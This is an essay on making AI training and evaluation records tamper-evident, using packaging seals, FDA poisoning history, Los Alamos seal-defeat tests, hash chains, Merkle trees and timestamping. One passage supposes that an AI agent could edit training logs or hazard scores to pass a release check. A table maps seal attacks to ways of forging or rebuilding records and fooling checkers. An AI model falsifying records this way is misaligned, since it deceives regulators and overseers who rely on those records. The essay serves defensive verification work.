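# No Seal Is Tamper-Proof: Layered and Changing Indicators for Verifying AI Training Records

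## What a seal does and what a training-run record contains

Tamper-evident packages, documents and records are designed so that interference leaves signs an inspector can find. Examples include the pop-up lid on a jam jar, the numbered seal on a shipping container and the printed band around a medicine bottle. Packaging engineers assume that someone with enough patience can get past any one of these devices.

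The records that AI developers keep raise a similar problem. A developer trains a model, records how it did so, tests the result and reports a score. The regulators and customers who rely on this account usually saw none of the work, and the account consists of computer files, which people can edit without leaving a visible mark. Nobody seems to have applied the packaging rule to such records as a whole. Cryptographers and machine-learning researchers have built many of the parts, but the match between those parts and the rule is an inference, and it is closer for some parts than for others.

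### Locks and seals

A lock delays entry, while a seal records that entry took place but does little or nothing to stop it. Roger Johnston and Jon Warner, who tested seals at Argonne National Laboratory, make this distinction in Army Sustainment (2012), a US Army logistics magazine. Johnston had earlier distinguished seals from intrusion alarms in American Scientist (2006). An alarm sounds at once and needs guards who can respond quickly, whereas a seal is suitable when it is good enough to find out later. A verifier, the party that checks an AI developer's record, is normally in that position, since it may read the record months after the training ended.

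Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, define defeating a seal as reaching what it protects without leaving evidence that the inspection protocol in use can detect. Cutting a seal off a container does not count, since the inspector will see that it is gone. Under this definition, a seal that works under one inspection routine can fail under another. Johnston and Warner call the procedures around a seal, from purchase and storage to inspection and reporting, its use protocol. They argue in Army Sustainment that a modest seal with a good protocol can detect tampering that a sophisticated seal used badly will miss. Likewise, a developer can publish a digital fingerprint of every file in its record, but the fingerprints won't reveal tampering unless someone recomputes them.

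This is also why specialists dislike the phrase "tamper-proof seal". American drug regulation officially used the milder term "tamper-resistant", but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came to think that even this overstated the protection. *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) proposed "tamper-evident" instead, after two people died from poisoned capsules whose packaging showed obvious signs of interference. The agency wanted the new term to remind buyers that no package is tamper-proof and that signs of tampering are useless unless somebody looks for them. The FDA's final rule of 1998 adopted the term and barred labels that imply a product is tamper-resistant or tamper-proof.

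### The packaging rule

The engineers' rule has three parts:

- Combine several indicators, because no single one is tamper-proof.
- Inspect the secondary ways into the package as well as the main one.
- Use custom markings and change them regularly, because counterfeiters learn to copy them.

An indicator here is any feature whose state shows whether someone altered the thing it protects. Using more than one is good practice, but the law doesn't require it for most over-the-counter medicines. The current regulation, *Tamper-evident packaging requirements for over-the-counter (OTC) human drug products* in the eCFR, requires a package to have "one or more indicators or barriers to entry". Two-piece gelatin capsules also need a seal on the capsule itself.

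Banknote design illustrates the case for several indicators. In the textbook chapter *Security Printing and Seals*, Ross Anderson calls it imprudent to rely on one protection technology. He says that if forgers learn to copy metal foils, the note should still carry a completely different feature, such as ink that changes color with the viewing angle. A second foil would not help much. In Army Sustainment, Johnston and Warner advise checking for secondary entry points by examining the hasp and every side of the container, including the top and bottom, because people surprisingly often put good seals on containers with holes in them. In 2004 the FDA gave a reason for changing the markings, writing that counterfeiters adapt rapidly to any particular measure, so the best way to authenticate a drug varies over time.

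### The two records

The models at issue are very large sets of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step, the software measures how badly the model does on a batch of data and shifts the weights so that the model does better. From time to time, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

In an example run of 100,000 steps, the developer saves the starting weights and then a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which makes 101 saved states with 100 stretches of training between them. The developer then gives the final model a hazard test, on which a lower score is safer, and declares the result. It may not release a model that scores above the 60% limit.

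The training-run record is the declared account of how the developer got from the first weights to the last. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a position paper without experiments, set out what such an account should hold:

- the data: which datasets, in which versions, and how the developer sampled from them
- the code: training scripts, configuration and version history
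- the software environment, down to the versions of critical libraries
- the settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the seeds for random choices
- the computing: type of chip, driver and toolchain versions
- the run itself: start and end times, a checksum of the training log and fingerprints of the output files

To recompute part of a run, a verifier also needs the intermediate checkpoints and the order in which the data was used. The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, comes closer to providing these. It fixes the list of documents and the initial weights before training starts. At every step or at chosen checkpoints, it adds an entry with the step number, the documents in the batch, the model's results on a validation set and a fingerprint of the updated weights. With one entry per checkpoint, the example run would produce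 100 entries after the opening one.

For evaluations, Tan and colleagues ask only for a summary of minimal checks and their fingerprints. That seems too little for a score that a release depends on. A declared score of 54% is meaningful only if the record also identifies the exact weights tested, the test version, the instructions and tools the model had, the number of attempts, the raw answers and the grading method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists confirming which model is being tested among the main obstacles to countries evaluating each other's models, along with keeping the process secure for both sides and having evaluations that work.

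### Who would alter them, and how

An outsider who breaks into the developer's systems may want to swap in a sabotaged checkpoint and make the training record match it. The threats Tan and colleagues consider include forged provenance and backdoored models, which misbehave only when a rare trigger appears. The outsider might also alter the evaluation record to get the sabotaged model through the release check. Employees may have more ordinary motives, such as hiding that they forgot to switch on a data filter or earning a bonus that depends on a score below 60%.

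An AI agent that launches training jobs and writes up the results may have the same file permissions as the employee it works for. If its instructions or its own training reward a passing result, it could get one by editing the log or the score, whether or not anyone intended that. Its closest counterpart in physical sealing is probably the employee who applies or checks the seals. Anderson points out that when many such employees are careless, a faulty seal does not by itself prove that one of them took a bribe. Similarly, if an agent often makes honest mistakes in its logs, a false entry would not by itself prove a dishonest edit.

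The developer is the hardest case because it writes the record, owns the machines, and could not release the model with a score of 61%. Anderson writes that some of the most difficult sealing problems arise when the enemy applies the seal. In two of his examples, nobody has to break a seal to cheat. A contractor makes more of a branded product than the brand owner ordered and sells the surplus, and a vineyard puts its vintage label on a thousand extra cases of bought-in wine.

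The reason is that a record can go wrong in three ways, and seals in the ordinary sense address one of them.

Someone can change an entry after it is recorded. Suppose a hazard test returns 64% and an employee records it correctly, but a week later changes the entry to 54%. This is like opening a carton and resealing it, and fingerprints of the files can expose the change. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype for small models trained on tables and images, generates a signed record when it runs a training job, and a verifier can later compare the files with the fingerprints in that record.

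An entry can also be false when written. The developer might record 54% when the test returned 64%, or declare a filtered dataset but train on the unfiltered one. Every fingerprint still matches because it was made from the false entry. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* states that its checks establish the integrity of the recorded evidence and do not verify that the training took place as recorded. Verifying that requires redoing some of the work. In proof-of-learning, as *SciCheck* (2026) describes it, the trainer logs intermediate checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier reruns part of the logged training and compares the results. In the example, the verifier might load the checkpoint from step 41,000, train for 1,000 steps on the recorded batches and check whether the result agrees with the checkpoint from step 42,000. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines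 occasional replays with quick measurements of the model's behavior, so that the verifier doesn't have to repeat an expensive run.

Finally, the developer may leave something out of the record, like the contractor's surplus stock. It may train the model on undeclared data for another 2,000 steps after step 100,000, or run the hazard test twelve times and record only the lowest score. Replaying the declared steps won't reveal either omission because those steps are genuine, so the verifier needs evidence from outside the record. Scher and Thiergart discuss one candidate, compute accounting, in which a data center registers what its chips were doing, lets others verify the register, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. This could expose a large hidden run, but eleven discarded attempts at a short test would be much harder to find because they would use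 far less computing.

### The cryptographic tools

The fingerprints mentioned so far are hashes, which are short values that a fixed public procedure computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 procedure turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. A verifier who recorded the hash of the step-42,000 checkpoint last month can tell whether today's file is identical. The recorded hash must be stored where a tamperer cannot edit it, because anyone who can edit both the file and the hash can compute a new hash to match the altered file. Physical seals have a similar weakness, since they depend on a database of serial numbers. Johnston and Warner estimate in Army Sustainment that 15 seconds with that database is typically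 enough to defeat one seal or many.

The holder of a secret key uses it to compute a digital signature from a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly these contents. It is not evidence that the contents are true, and a thief who copies the key can produce signatures that are just as valid as the owner's.

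A commitment is a short published value that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. A plain hash does not quite manage this for short files. A score given to one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values, from 0.0 to 100.0, and a curious rival can hash them all and see which one matches. So the developer draws a long random number r, joins it to the contents m and publishes

c = H(r, m)

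where H is the hash procedure. Outsiders can no longer guess m by trial. When the developer later reveals r and m, anyone can recompute c, and the developer has no practical way to find different contents that would give the same value.

*OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing training done by an outside provider, requires the provider to commit to its sequence of saved states before it learns which intervals the auditors will inspect. This prevents the provider from substituting new states for those intervals alone, but it doesn't guarantee that the states were genuine when the provider committed to them.

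A trusted execution environment is a walled-off part of a processor where even the machine's owner cannot read the data or alter the program while it runs. An attestation is a statement, signed by a key held in the hardware, about which software ran there. (Software engineers also use the word for any signed claim about how someone produced a file, and Tan and colleagues use it in that sense.) The hardware version helps when the developer owns the machines, because the signature does not come from the developer, but anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements. Scher and Thiergart propose using these environments for evaluations. Only code that both parties approve would run, neither would see the other's secrets, and a check of the weights could establish that the model being tested is the one in use. They also warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a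 well-resourced state.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could prove that a committed model scores below 60% on a committed test without disclosing the weights or the questions. Proving that all 100,000 training steps were correct is a much larger task. The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* does not include such a proof, since each step would need zk-SNARKs, a compact kind of zero-knowledge proof, or a similar method. Instead, it provides a tamper-evident record that someone can check after training.

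## Where the packaging rule comes from and how physical seals fail

US drug packaging rules grew out of a series of poisonings. The FDA repeatedly changed its requirements for manufacturers in response, so the history is a rough test of how much each kind of indicator helps. Most of the other evidence comes from a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that spent years learning to open seals without leaving a trace.

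### The poisonings and the rules

In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that contained cyanide. According to the FDA, someone had added the poison after the capsules reached stores. The packaging met every federal requirement of the time, but its design did not make tampering visible. That November, the agency issued its first tamper-resistant packaging rule, which required most over-the-counter medicines to have an indicator or barrier that would show buyers if someone had tampered with the package. The indicator or barrier needed a distinctive design or marking to make it harder to substitute, and the label had to tell buyers about this feature.

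Tylenol's maker did more than this. Its new package had a box with glued end flaps, a plastic shrink seal around the cap and neck of the bottle, and a foil seal glued over the mouth. In February 1986, Diane Elsroth took two capsules from one of these packages and died of cyanide poisoning. Her boyfriend remembered that when he opened it, the flaps were still glued, the shrink seal looked undisturbed and the foil was unbroken, according to the ruling on her estate's lawsuit, *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (Goettel, 1988). The judge thought that someone had most likely bought or stolen the package, poisoned several capsules, resealed everything and put it back on the shelf, though nobody established exactly how. Two of the three indicators depended on glue, so a person who could open and restore a glued joint may have needed only one more skill to get past all three.

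Pharmacy Times' *Changes in the Law Result From OTC Drug Product Tampering* describes another poisoner of the period, Stella Nickell, who put cyanide in Excedrin capsules and killed her husband and a stranger. She wanted his death to look like part of a random poisoning, which would have increased the insurance payment. Her plan seems to have relied on people discovering the tampering and blaming someone else. A broken seal shows that somebody got in, but not who, and a failed hash check has the same limitation.

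In 1989, the FDA responded to the continuing deaths by requiring at least two tamper-indicating packaging features for two-piece hard gelatin capsules, unless the capsules themselves had seals. Every known death from contaminated over-the-counter drugs had involved this type of capsule. The agency reasoned that an additional feature would make buyers more likely to notice tampering. This is plausible if the tamperer is careless with one of the features, but the 1986 Tylenol package already had three.

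The new rule had been in effect for a year when two people in Washington State died and a third became gravely ill after taking counterfeit Sudafed capsules. The package complied with the rules, and the tampering was crude. The FDA listed the signs:

- The capsules were larger than real Sudafed capsules.
- They had no company logo, no "Sudafed" imprint and no blue gelatin band.
- They contained a yellowish powder instead of white granules.
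- Someone had cut the foil backing of the blister card.
- The lot numbers on the card did not match those on the carton.

A person who handled every layer of the 1986 package seems not to have noticed the tampering. The 1991 victims either did not look or did not know what a real capsule looked like, so another indicator would probably have done little to protect them.

Buyers also need to know what packaging to expect. In its 1998 rule, the FDA pointed out that a tamperer could remove some inner seals, film wrappers and shrink bands without alerting a buyer unfamiliar with the normal packaging. The FDA's *CPG Sec. 450.500* (1992), a guide to applying the earlier rules, had already tried to address this problem. It objected to warnings printed on bottle caps, since a tamperer could swap the cap for a blank one. It also said that if the protective feature was on the carton, the bottle inside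 should tell buyers to expect a carton. Similarly, a verifier who receives 97 log entries from the example training run will notice that three are missing only if another source shows there should be 100.

The same guide withdrew approval from several features, partly because tamperers could copy or reapply them, which is also the reason for changing markings. Tinted wrappers no longer counted as distinctive because the public might be able to get the material. The way to remove and replace one type of shrink seal had become widely known. Ordinary tape seals and glued cartons, including the kind Tylenol had used, no longer met the standard either.

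The 1998 rule moved an indicator onto the medicine itself. Every two-piece hard gelatin capsule had to have a seal, while the package needed only one tamper-evident feature. The FDA argued that a tamperer would find it hard to separate and rejoin a sealed capsule without leaving obvious signs. It also worried that tamperers could substitute unsealed capsules still on the market for sealed ones, so sealing the last 22 or so products would help protect the others. The agency estimated the cost at $5.5 million. The closest digital equivalent is probably fingerprinting the model's weights as well as the report that describes them.

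The FDA had seriously considered banning the capsules, but decided against it partly because buyers might then stop checking other medicines. Some commenters similarly objected that the seals would create a false sense of security. Another complained that the rule shifted the burden onto "unsuspecting sick and poor consumers". The agency replied that any such program depends partly on buyers' attention.

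It is less clear whether changing the wording from "tamper-resistant" to "tamper-evident" made buyers more attentive. In Packaging World's *Drug makers worry over new FDA rules*, an industry representative said the manufacturers' association knew of no evidence that either term had a measurable effect. The FDA conceded that people who don't regularly read labels might not notice the change. In 1994 it had suggested a more testable performance standard, based on the probability that a consumer would recognize tampering within a set time. It dropped the idea in 1998, saying that such measurements might rank technologies prematurely. There were too few poisonings to show how much any single rule change helped.

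The regulation, 21 CFR 211.132, still has no numerical standard. As the eCFR gives it after an amendment in June 2024, it keeps the capsule seal and has these other main requirements:

- **Scope.** It covers over-the-counter drugs that the public can reach while they are on sale, except skin products, toothpastes, insulin and lozenges.
- **Evidence.** If an indicator or barrier is "breached or missing", consumers can reasonably expect to see evidence of tampering.
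- **Distinctiveness.** Either nobody can duplicate the package with common materials or processes, or an indicator carries an identifying characteristic, such as a pattern or logo.
- **Durability.** The feature must stay intact under reasonable handling during manufacture, distribution and display.
- **Labeling.** A prominent statement must identify every feature used, including any capsule seal and identifying characteristic. It must sit where it will survive if the feature is broken or missing.

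Manufacturers can petition for an exemption if they explain why compliance is unnecessary or impossible and what other steps they could take to prevent tampering. The regulation's opening paragraph still uses the old term "tamper-resistant".

### What people notice

In *An Evaluation of Tamper-Resistant Packaging*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, Iwaszkiewicz (1991) measured detection by interviewing consumers individually and asking whether they thought a package had been tampered with, before and after they opened it. The packages used five features: a shrink band, a membrane seal, a plastic overwrap, a blister pack and a vacuum button on the lid. Every feature failed to some degree to reveal tampering. Consumers detected more tampering after opening the package, but they still missed some, and they could look at the correct part of the package without seeing the difference.

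Experience may not make people much better at spotting tampering. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) describes a brief test at a conference on security seals, where 72 tamper-detection experts examined food and drug products, some of which an undergraduate had quickly tampered with using easily available tools. The experts did no better than chance. Johnston does not break the result down by product, so the test is evidence that visual inspection can fail badly, but weak evidence for any particular detection rate.

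Johnston's team also forged impressions of clay seals, using materials available thousands of years ago. Volunteers misjudged nearly a third of the impressions and tended to call too many counterfeit, even though they knew that fakes were a small minority. The fakes had shrunk by 7.5% or 9.5% on average, depending on the material of the cast. A side-by-side comparison with a genuine impression could reveal this, but modern inspectors rarely have a genuine seal to compare.

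A hash gives a verifier the reference that these inspectors lacked. The verifier also doesn't have to judge whether a small difference matters, because two hashes either match or don't. With physical seals, a more suspicious inspector usually catches more tampering but also rejects more intact seals. In *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston and Garcia consider missing tampering and rejecting an intact seal about equally undesirable in most applications, because a false accusation can have serious consequences. Digital checks involve the same tradeoff when they have to allow for small differences that occur without tampering.

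### The Los Alamos tests

The first large study by Johnston and Garcia covered 94 seal designs, most of them in widespread use, including 28 adhesive tapes, 18 metal cable seals and 3 electronic devices. The researchers demonstrated between one and three successful attacks on each design, 132 in all. One person could carry the equipment for any of the attacks, and it cost $56 on average. The attacks took between 3 seconds and 125 minutes, with a mean of 4.3 minutes. In most of them, the attacker opened the seal, closed it again and repaired the damage, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory press release *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997).

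Expensive seals took hardly any longer to defeat than cheap ones. The correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. On average, spending another dollar on each seal added less than a second to that time.

Later rounds gave similar results. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported 289 attacks on 198 seals, and every seal failed. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, by Johnston, Warner and colleagues, later reported totals of 393 attacks and 244 designs, including some for nuclear safeguards. The fastest attack on each seal took 1.4 minutes on average, and 43 seconds or less for half the seals. The earlier mean was 4.3 minutes, but it included slower attacks, so the difference does not show that seals had become worse. The seals varied in price by a factor of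 10,000, yet the correlation between price and defeat time was only 0.10. For half the seals, the team needed 12 minutes or less to think of an attack that eventually worked, though learning to carry it out well often took much longer.

The electronic seals did not perform noticeably better than the others. In 2006, Johnston attributed this to their having more parts to attack and to inspectors trusting the electronic reader too much. Inspectors may accept a good reading even when the seal is obviously damaged. Someone who sees a green check mark beside an AI developer's signed record could make the same mistake.

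Johnston later led similar work at Argonne National Laboratory. *Argonne Vulnerability Assessment Team* (2012), the laboratory's leaflet about the group, reports that the team had assessed well over 1,000 devices, systems and programs, including locks, biometric readers and voting machines. It says the team showed how to defeat all these technologies easily and devised many practical countermeasures. The leaflet extends the earlier results to more kinds of technology but adds little precision, because it gives no times or success rates.

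All of these figures describe what a well-practiced person can do to a seal that the team has already studied. The attack times leave out planning and practice. Johnston and Garcia also acknowledge that the inspectors in their tests and demonstrations were unusually alert, were often among the best available and did not always follow their normal routine. Sponsors rarely paid for blind tests, so the studies do not show how often an ordinary inspector would miss an attack by an ordinary thief. In other ways, the team was at a disadvantage compared with a real attacker. It sometimes received a single sample and had to return it undamaged, while a real attacker could probably get many, because most manufacturers give them away.

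The team graded each defeat by the most careful inspection it could survive:

1. the usual inspection
2. an unusually careful look at the outside
3. opening the seal and examining the inside as well
4. the best available forensic analysis

About 15% of the 289 attacks reached the fourth grade, meaning the researchers could identify no way to detect them. A better inspection could detect the other 85%, which fits the later finding that 60% of the attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures. These more often involved changing how people install and inspect seals than changing the seals themselves. Another 27% had countermeasures that were feasible but harder or more expensive.

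The tests strongly support the premise of the packaging rule, that no single indicator is enough. They provide much less evidence about whether a combination works, because the team mostly attacked seals one at a time, whereas users often combine them with fences, guards and alarms. Johnston and Garcia call the interactions among these layers extraordinarily difficult to analyze. According to the 1997 press release, defeating one seal does not automatically mean the whole security program has failed.

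### Ten kinds of attack

The team has identified at least 105 ways to attack a seal. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, sorts most of them into ten categories. The counterparts in the table's last column are inferences that do not come from Johnston.

| Category | Attack on a physical seal | Counterpart for a digital record |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | Open the seal without damage or evidence | Changing a file so that an outdated type of hash still matches |
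| Unsealing | Open it, then repair or hide the damage | Editing an entry and recomputing the hashes that depend on it |
| Backdoor | Plant a defect before anyone uses the seal | Weakening the logging software before training starts |
| Seal data | Alter serial numbers or inspection reports | Replacing the reference hashes or the verifier's findings |
| Seal reader | Tamper with or deceive the device that checks the seal | Making the checking program report a match every time |
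| Electronic | Attack the sensors, power, signals or encryption | Extracting a signing key from the hardware |
| Replicating | Have a duplicate made at the seal factory | Getting a second valid key from whoever issues them |
| Counterfeiting | Make a duplicate outside the factory | Inventing logs and checkpoints that look genuine |
| Failure mode | Challenge the security program, or wait for a mistake and exploit it | Making a change during an outage, when gaps look innocent |
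| Sabotaging the sealing | Apply the wrong seal, or leave the door open when sealing it | Signing a score that was false from the start |

Johnston uses "backdoor" to mean a defect that someone plants in the seal beforehand. The term doesn't refer to the secondary entrances that packaging engineers tell people to inspect, though those can be a serious weakness too. Johnston, Warner and colleagues found that many consumer packages were easy to penetrate and repair at a spot the tamper-evident feature didn't cover.

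Only the pick attack in the table needs a weak hash procedure. The others target the keys, the software, the reference values or the people around the hash, so they can succeed while SHA-256 works as intended, and a longer hash would not stop them. Johnston writes that defeating a seal is mostly about fooling people and much less about beating hardware, even for electronic seals.

Counterfeiting applies less directly to training records. In slides for a 2010 talk at ShmooCon, a hacker conference, Johnston's group argued that counterfeiting seals is usually easier than manufacturers claim because the attacker often has to copy only the superficial appearance. This doesn't work against a hash, because a value that only resembles the correct one won't match. But a made-up training log could still convince someone who reads it without recomputing anything.

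### Seals that store proof of no tampering

Johnston thinks conventional seals share a basic design flaw. When someone opens one, it has to keep the evidence until an inspector arrives, perhaps weeks later. In the meantime, the intruder can repair the damage, erase the alarm or fit a new seal.

His team's alternative is the anti-evidence seal. The user first stores secret information in the seal that means "no tampering so far". If the seal detects an opening, it immediately erases that information. The intruder has no alarm to hide, and an identical replacement seal is useless without the secret.

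The Time Trap, a prototype with about $8 of parts, shows how this works. It sits inside the container and usually detects an opening with a light sensor:

1. When the user switches it on, it chooses a secret random key, and the user keeps a record of it.
2. Every minute, it uses the key and the time to calculate a new two-letter code, but shows nothing on its display.
3. When light enters, it erases the key within microseconds. It then permanently displays the time of opening and the code for that minute.
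4. The inspector, who has just opened the container, reads the display. Anyone with the key can check that the time is right and that the code belongs to it.

Suppose an intruder opens the container at 2:10 and the inspector opens it at 5:00. The display will be stuck at 2:10. To hide this, the intruder would need a seal that shows the correct code for 5:00, but the key needed to calculate that code is gone. Each of the code's two letters comes from a set of 13, so there are 169 possible codes, and the intruder's only guess has a 0.59% chance of being right.

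An intruder who knows the formula could try to work backward from the 2:10 code to the key. But there are 65,535 possible keys and only 169 codes, so each code fits roughly 400 keys, and seeing one code gives the intruder about a 0.25% chance of picking the right key. These key and code counts are small for cryptography, where keys commonly have 128 bits or more, but they are large enough when the attacker cannot test a guess before the inspector sees it.

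A related prototype for trucks replaces the code with a spoken slogan. The inspector's handheld unit selects one of 135 slogans for each shipment and plays it at inspection if nobody has broken in. After a break-in it plays a different one, so the intruder gets no sign that the break-in was detected. The designers preferred speech because high-tech readers tend to distract inspectors from the shipment.

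Anti-evidence seals have not had the testing that made the team's results on ordinary seals persuasive. They were prototypes, and the designers described their own security ratings as speculation. A dead battery looks the same as tampering, so false alarms are possible. The method also requires keeping the secret key from the person who might tamper. If an AI developer chose the key for a seal on its own servers, it could open the servers and then calculate the code the inspector expected.

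Anti-evidence seals can also catch inspectors who report checks they never made. Johnston calls this "gundecking", an old naval term for shirking, and says it is a real problem for many tamper-detection programs. An inspector can report that an ordinary seal is intact without looking at it, but with an anti-evidence seal, headquarters can withhold the correct code and ask the inspector to report it. Finding the code takes nearly as much work as checking the seal, so an inspector gains little by faking the check.

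Digital verification has the same weakness if the inspector receives the expected hash along with the file, since copying the hash into a report is easier than recomputing it. A supervisor who has a trusted copy of the file m could instead send the inspector a new random number r and ask for H(r, m), the hash of the two joined together. The inspector can't work this out from the old hash and has to process the file. A correct answer shows that someone did the calculation, but the inspector could have passed the question on to the developer.

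## Logs that show when an entry was changed

If a developer hashes each entry in its training-run record separately, it has to keep every hash where a tamperer can't edit it, and removing one entry leaves no mark on the others. Linking the entries deals with both problems. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it difficult to insert or remove an entry without leaving signs. Digital files have no binding, so Haber and Stornetta used hashes to link each new entry to the ones before it.

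### A chain of four entries

Suppose that the developer in the example adds an entry after every 1,000 steps, giving the data, the settings and the hash of the new checkpoint. During the second thousand steps, an employee forgets to switch on the data filter, and the software correctly records "filter off". To build a hash chain, the software joins each entry to the previous hash and hashes the two together:

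h1 = H(h0, entry 1), h2 = H(h1, entry 2), and so on.

The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* has this structure, with a fingerprint of the initial weights as the starting value h0.

A week later, the employee changes "filter off" to "filter on". The table compares the hashes stored in the log with those a verifier would now compute from the entries. It uses invented four-character hashes, but real ones are much longer.

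| Entry | Content | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 1 to 1,000, filter on | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Steps 1,001 to 2,000, filter off (now "on") | a94b | 03d7 |
| 3 | Steps 2,001 to 3,000, filter on | 5f20 | e8b6 |
| 4 | Steps 3,001 to 4,000, filter on | d3c8 | 416a |

Nobody touched entries 3 and 4, but their hashes no longer match because each hash depends on the one before it. Deleting entry 2, or swapping it with entry 3, would also change the last hash. A verifier who has kept only d3c8 can therefore check all four entries, but would need the other stored hashes to know which entry had changed.

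According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most AI agents lack even this protection because they write to a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian propose a tamper-evident log that also records human decisions, such as who approved a release or waived a rule. In the example, such an entry could show whether a manager had allowed the unfiltered steps. Ojewale and colleagues note that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act already requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, and they provide a software library for keeping the kind of log they propose.

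### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain, a verifier needs a hash for every later entry, which is cumbersome when the log is very long. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives the example of a log with 80 million entries. Proving that the log contained a randomly chosen entry would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB, with a hash chain. With the paper's version of a Merkle tree, the proof took about 3 KB.

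A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one, called the root, is left. For the four entries in the example, the software first hashes each entry to get a1, a2, a3 and a4. It then computes

P = H(a1, a2), Q = H(a3, a4), and the root R4 = H(P, Q).

A verifier who trusts R4 and wants to check entry 2 needs only a1 and Q from the developer. The verifier hashes entry 2 to get a2, combines it with a1 to get P, combines P with Q and compares the result with R4. This is called an inclusion proof, and it doesn't require the developer to disclose the other three entries, which may contain trade secrets. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 100 entries needs at most 7 hashes and a log of 100,000 needs at most 17.

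The verifier also needs to know that a newer log extends the older one without changing it. Suppose the developer adds entries 5, 6 and 7, whose combined hash is S. The new root is

R7 = H(R4, S).

A verifier who kept R4 from the earlier visit asks for S, computes H(R4, S) and compares it with the new root. If the developer had changed entry 2 since then, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to R4, and the developer would have no practical way to find an S that produced the new root. This check is called a consistency proof. It needs only one hash here because the old log's four entries exactly fill one half of the new tree. A verifier who last saw three entries would need four hashes.

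*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies both kinds of proof for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can search these logs for certificates that an issuer should not have granted. The logs put a 0 in front of an entry before hashing it and a 1 in front of a pair of hashes, because otherwise someone might be able to pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

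Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 signed entries a second on one processor core in 2009, while the example run needs one entry per 1,000 training steps.

### Rebuilding the whole log

The employee's edit was detectable because the stored hashes stayed the same. A developer that holds every copy of the log and every key can change the hashes too. After editing entry 2, it recomputes h2, h3 and h4, signs the new final value and deletes the old log. For 100 entries, this would take a computer a fraction of a second. The new log is valid, and a Merkle tree is just as easy to rebuild.

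*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes audit trails for AI agents, objects that Amazon's CloudTrail service provides integrity checks for cloud logs but requires users to trust Amazon as the operator. That is no help if Amazon is a party to the dispute. Haber and Stornetta recognized a similar limit in 1991, concluding that the only way to cheat their linked timestamps was to prepare a fake chain "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger". Their chain ran through the files of many customers, whom a challenger could call one after another. A developer's private log has no other customers, so the developer can fake the whole chain without an accomplice.

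The remedy is to give someone else the latest value before the developer has a reason to change the log.

### Publication and timestamps

Surety, a company that has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, has printed its current hash in the New York Times (Decentralized Thoughts, *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, 2020). To rewrite its log unnoticed, Surety would have to alter the newspapers in libraries and people's homes. A modern alternative is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. FG-Trac, the system in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), collects training logs into a Merkle tree and publishes only the root on a blockchain. The logs can stay private, and the root is the same size however long they become.

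Publication matters more than the strength of the hash. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that someone manipulates a log of N entries undetected:

P ≤ N × 2^(−κ)

Here κ measures the strength of the hash function in bits. With 100 entries and a κ of 128, the probability of undetected manipulation is at most about 3 in 10^37. This limit holds only if someone exports the roots from the system and preserves them. If the developer keeps the only copy, the probability depends on the developer's honesty.

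A developer that publishes a hash of its log every Monday can still rewrite Tuesday's entry until the following Monday. Publishing every hour would shorten this period and take little extra work, because each publication is a single hash.

Instead of publishing the value, the developer can send it to a timestamping service. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. It never sees the underlying file and doesn't need to store anything. However, a dishonest service could sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta proposed two ways to prevent this.

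One way to prevent back-dating is to link the certificates. Each certificate includes information from the previous customer's certificate, and each customer later learns who came next. To back-date a file to March, the service would have to insert it among certificates that its March customers already hold.

The other approach is to spread the trust among many people. The file's hash determines which k people must sign the timestamp, so the person requesting it cannot choose the signers. If a fraction ε of the possible signers are dishonest, a forger has to try about (1/ε)^k different hashes before one selects only dishonest people. If a tenth are dishonest and 12 signatures are required, a forger needs a trillion attempts on average. The disadvantage is that many people must be available to sign promptly.

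A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date, but not how much older the file is or whether other versions exist. A developer could timestamp two versions of entry 2, one saying "filter off" and the other "filter on", and later produce whichever was more convenient. The timestamping service would receive only two hashes with no visible connection. Requiring the developer to record all entries in one log would prevent this, provided that everyone sees the same log.

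### Different logs for different readers

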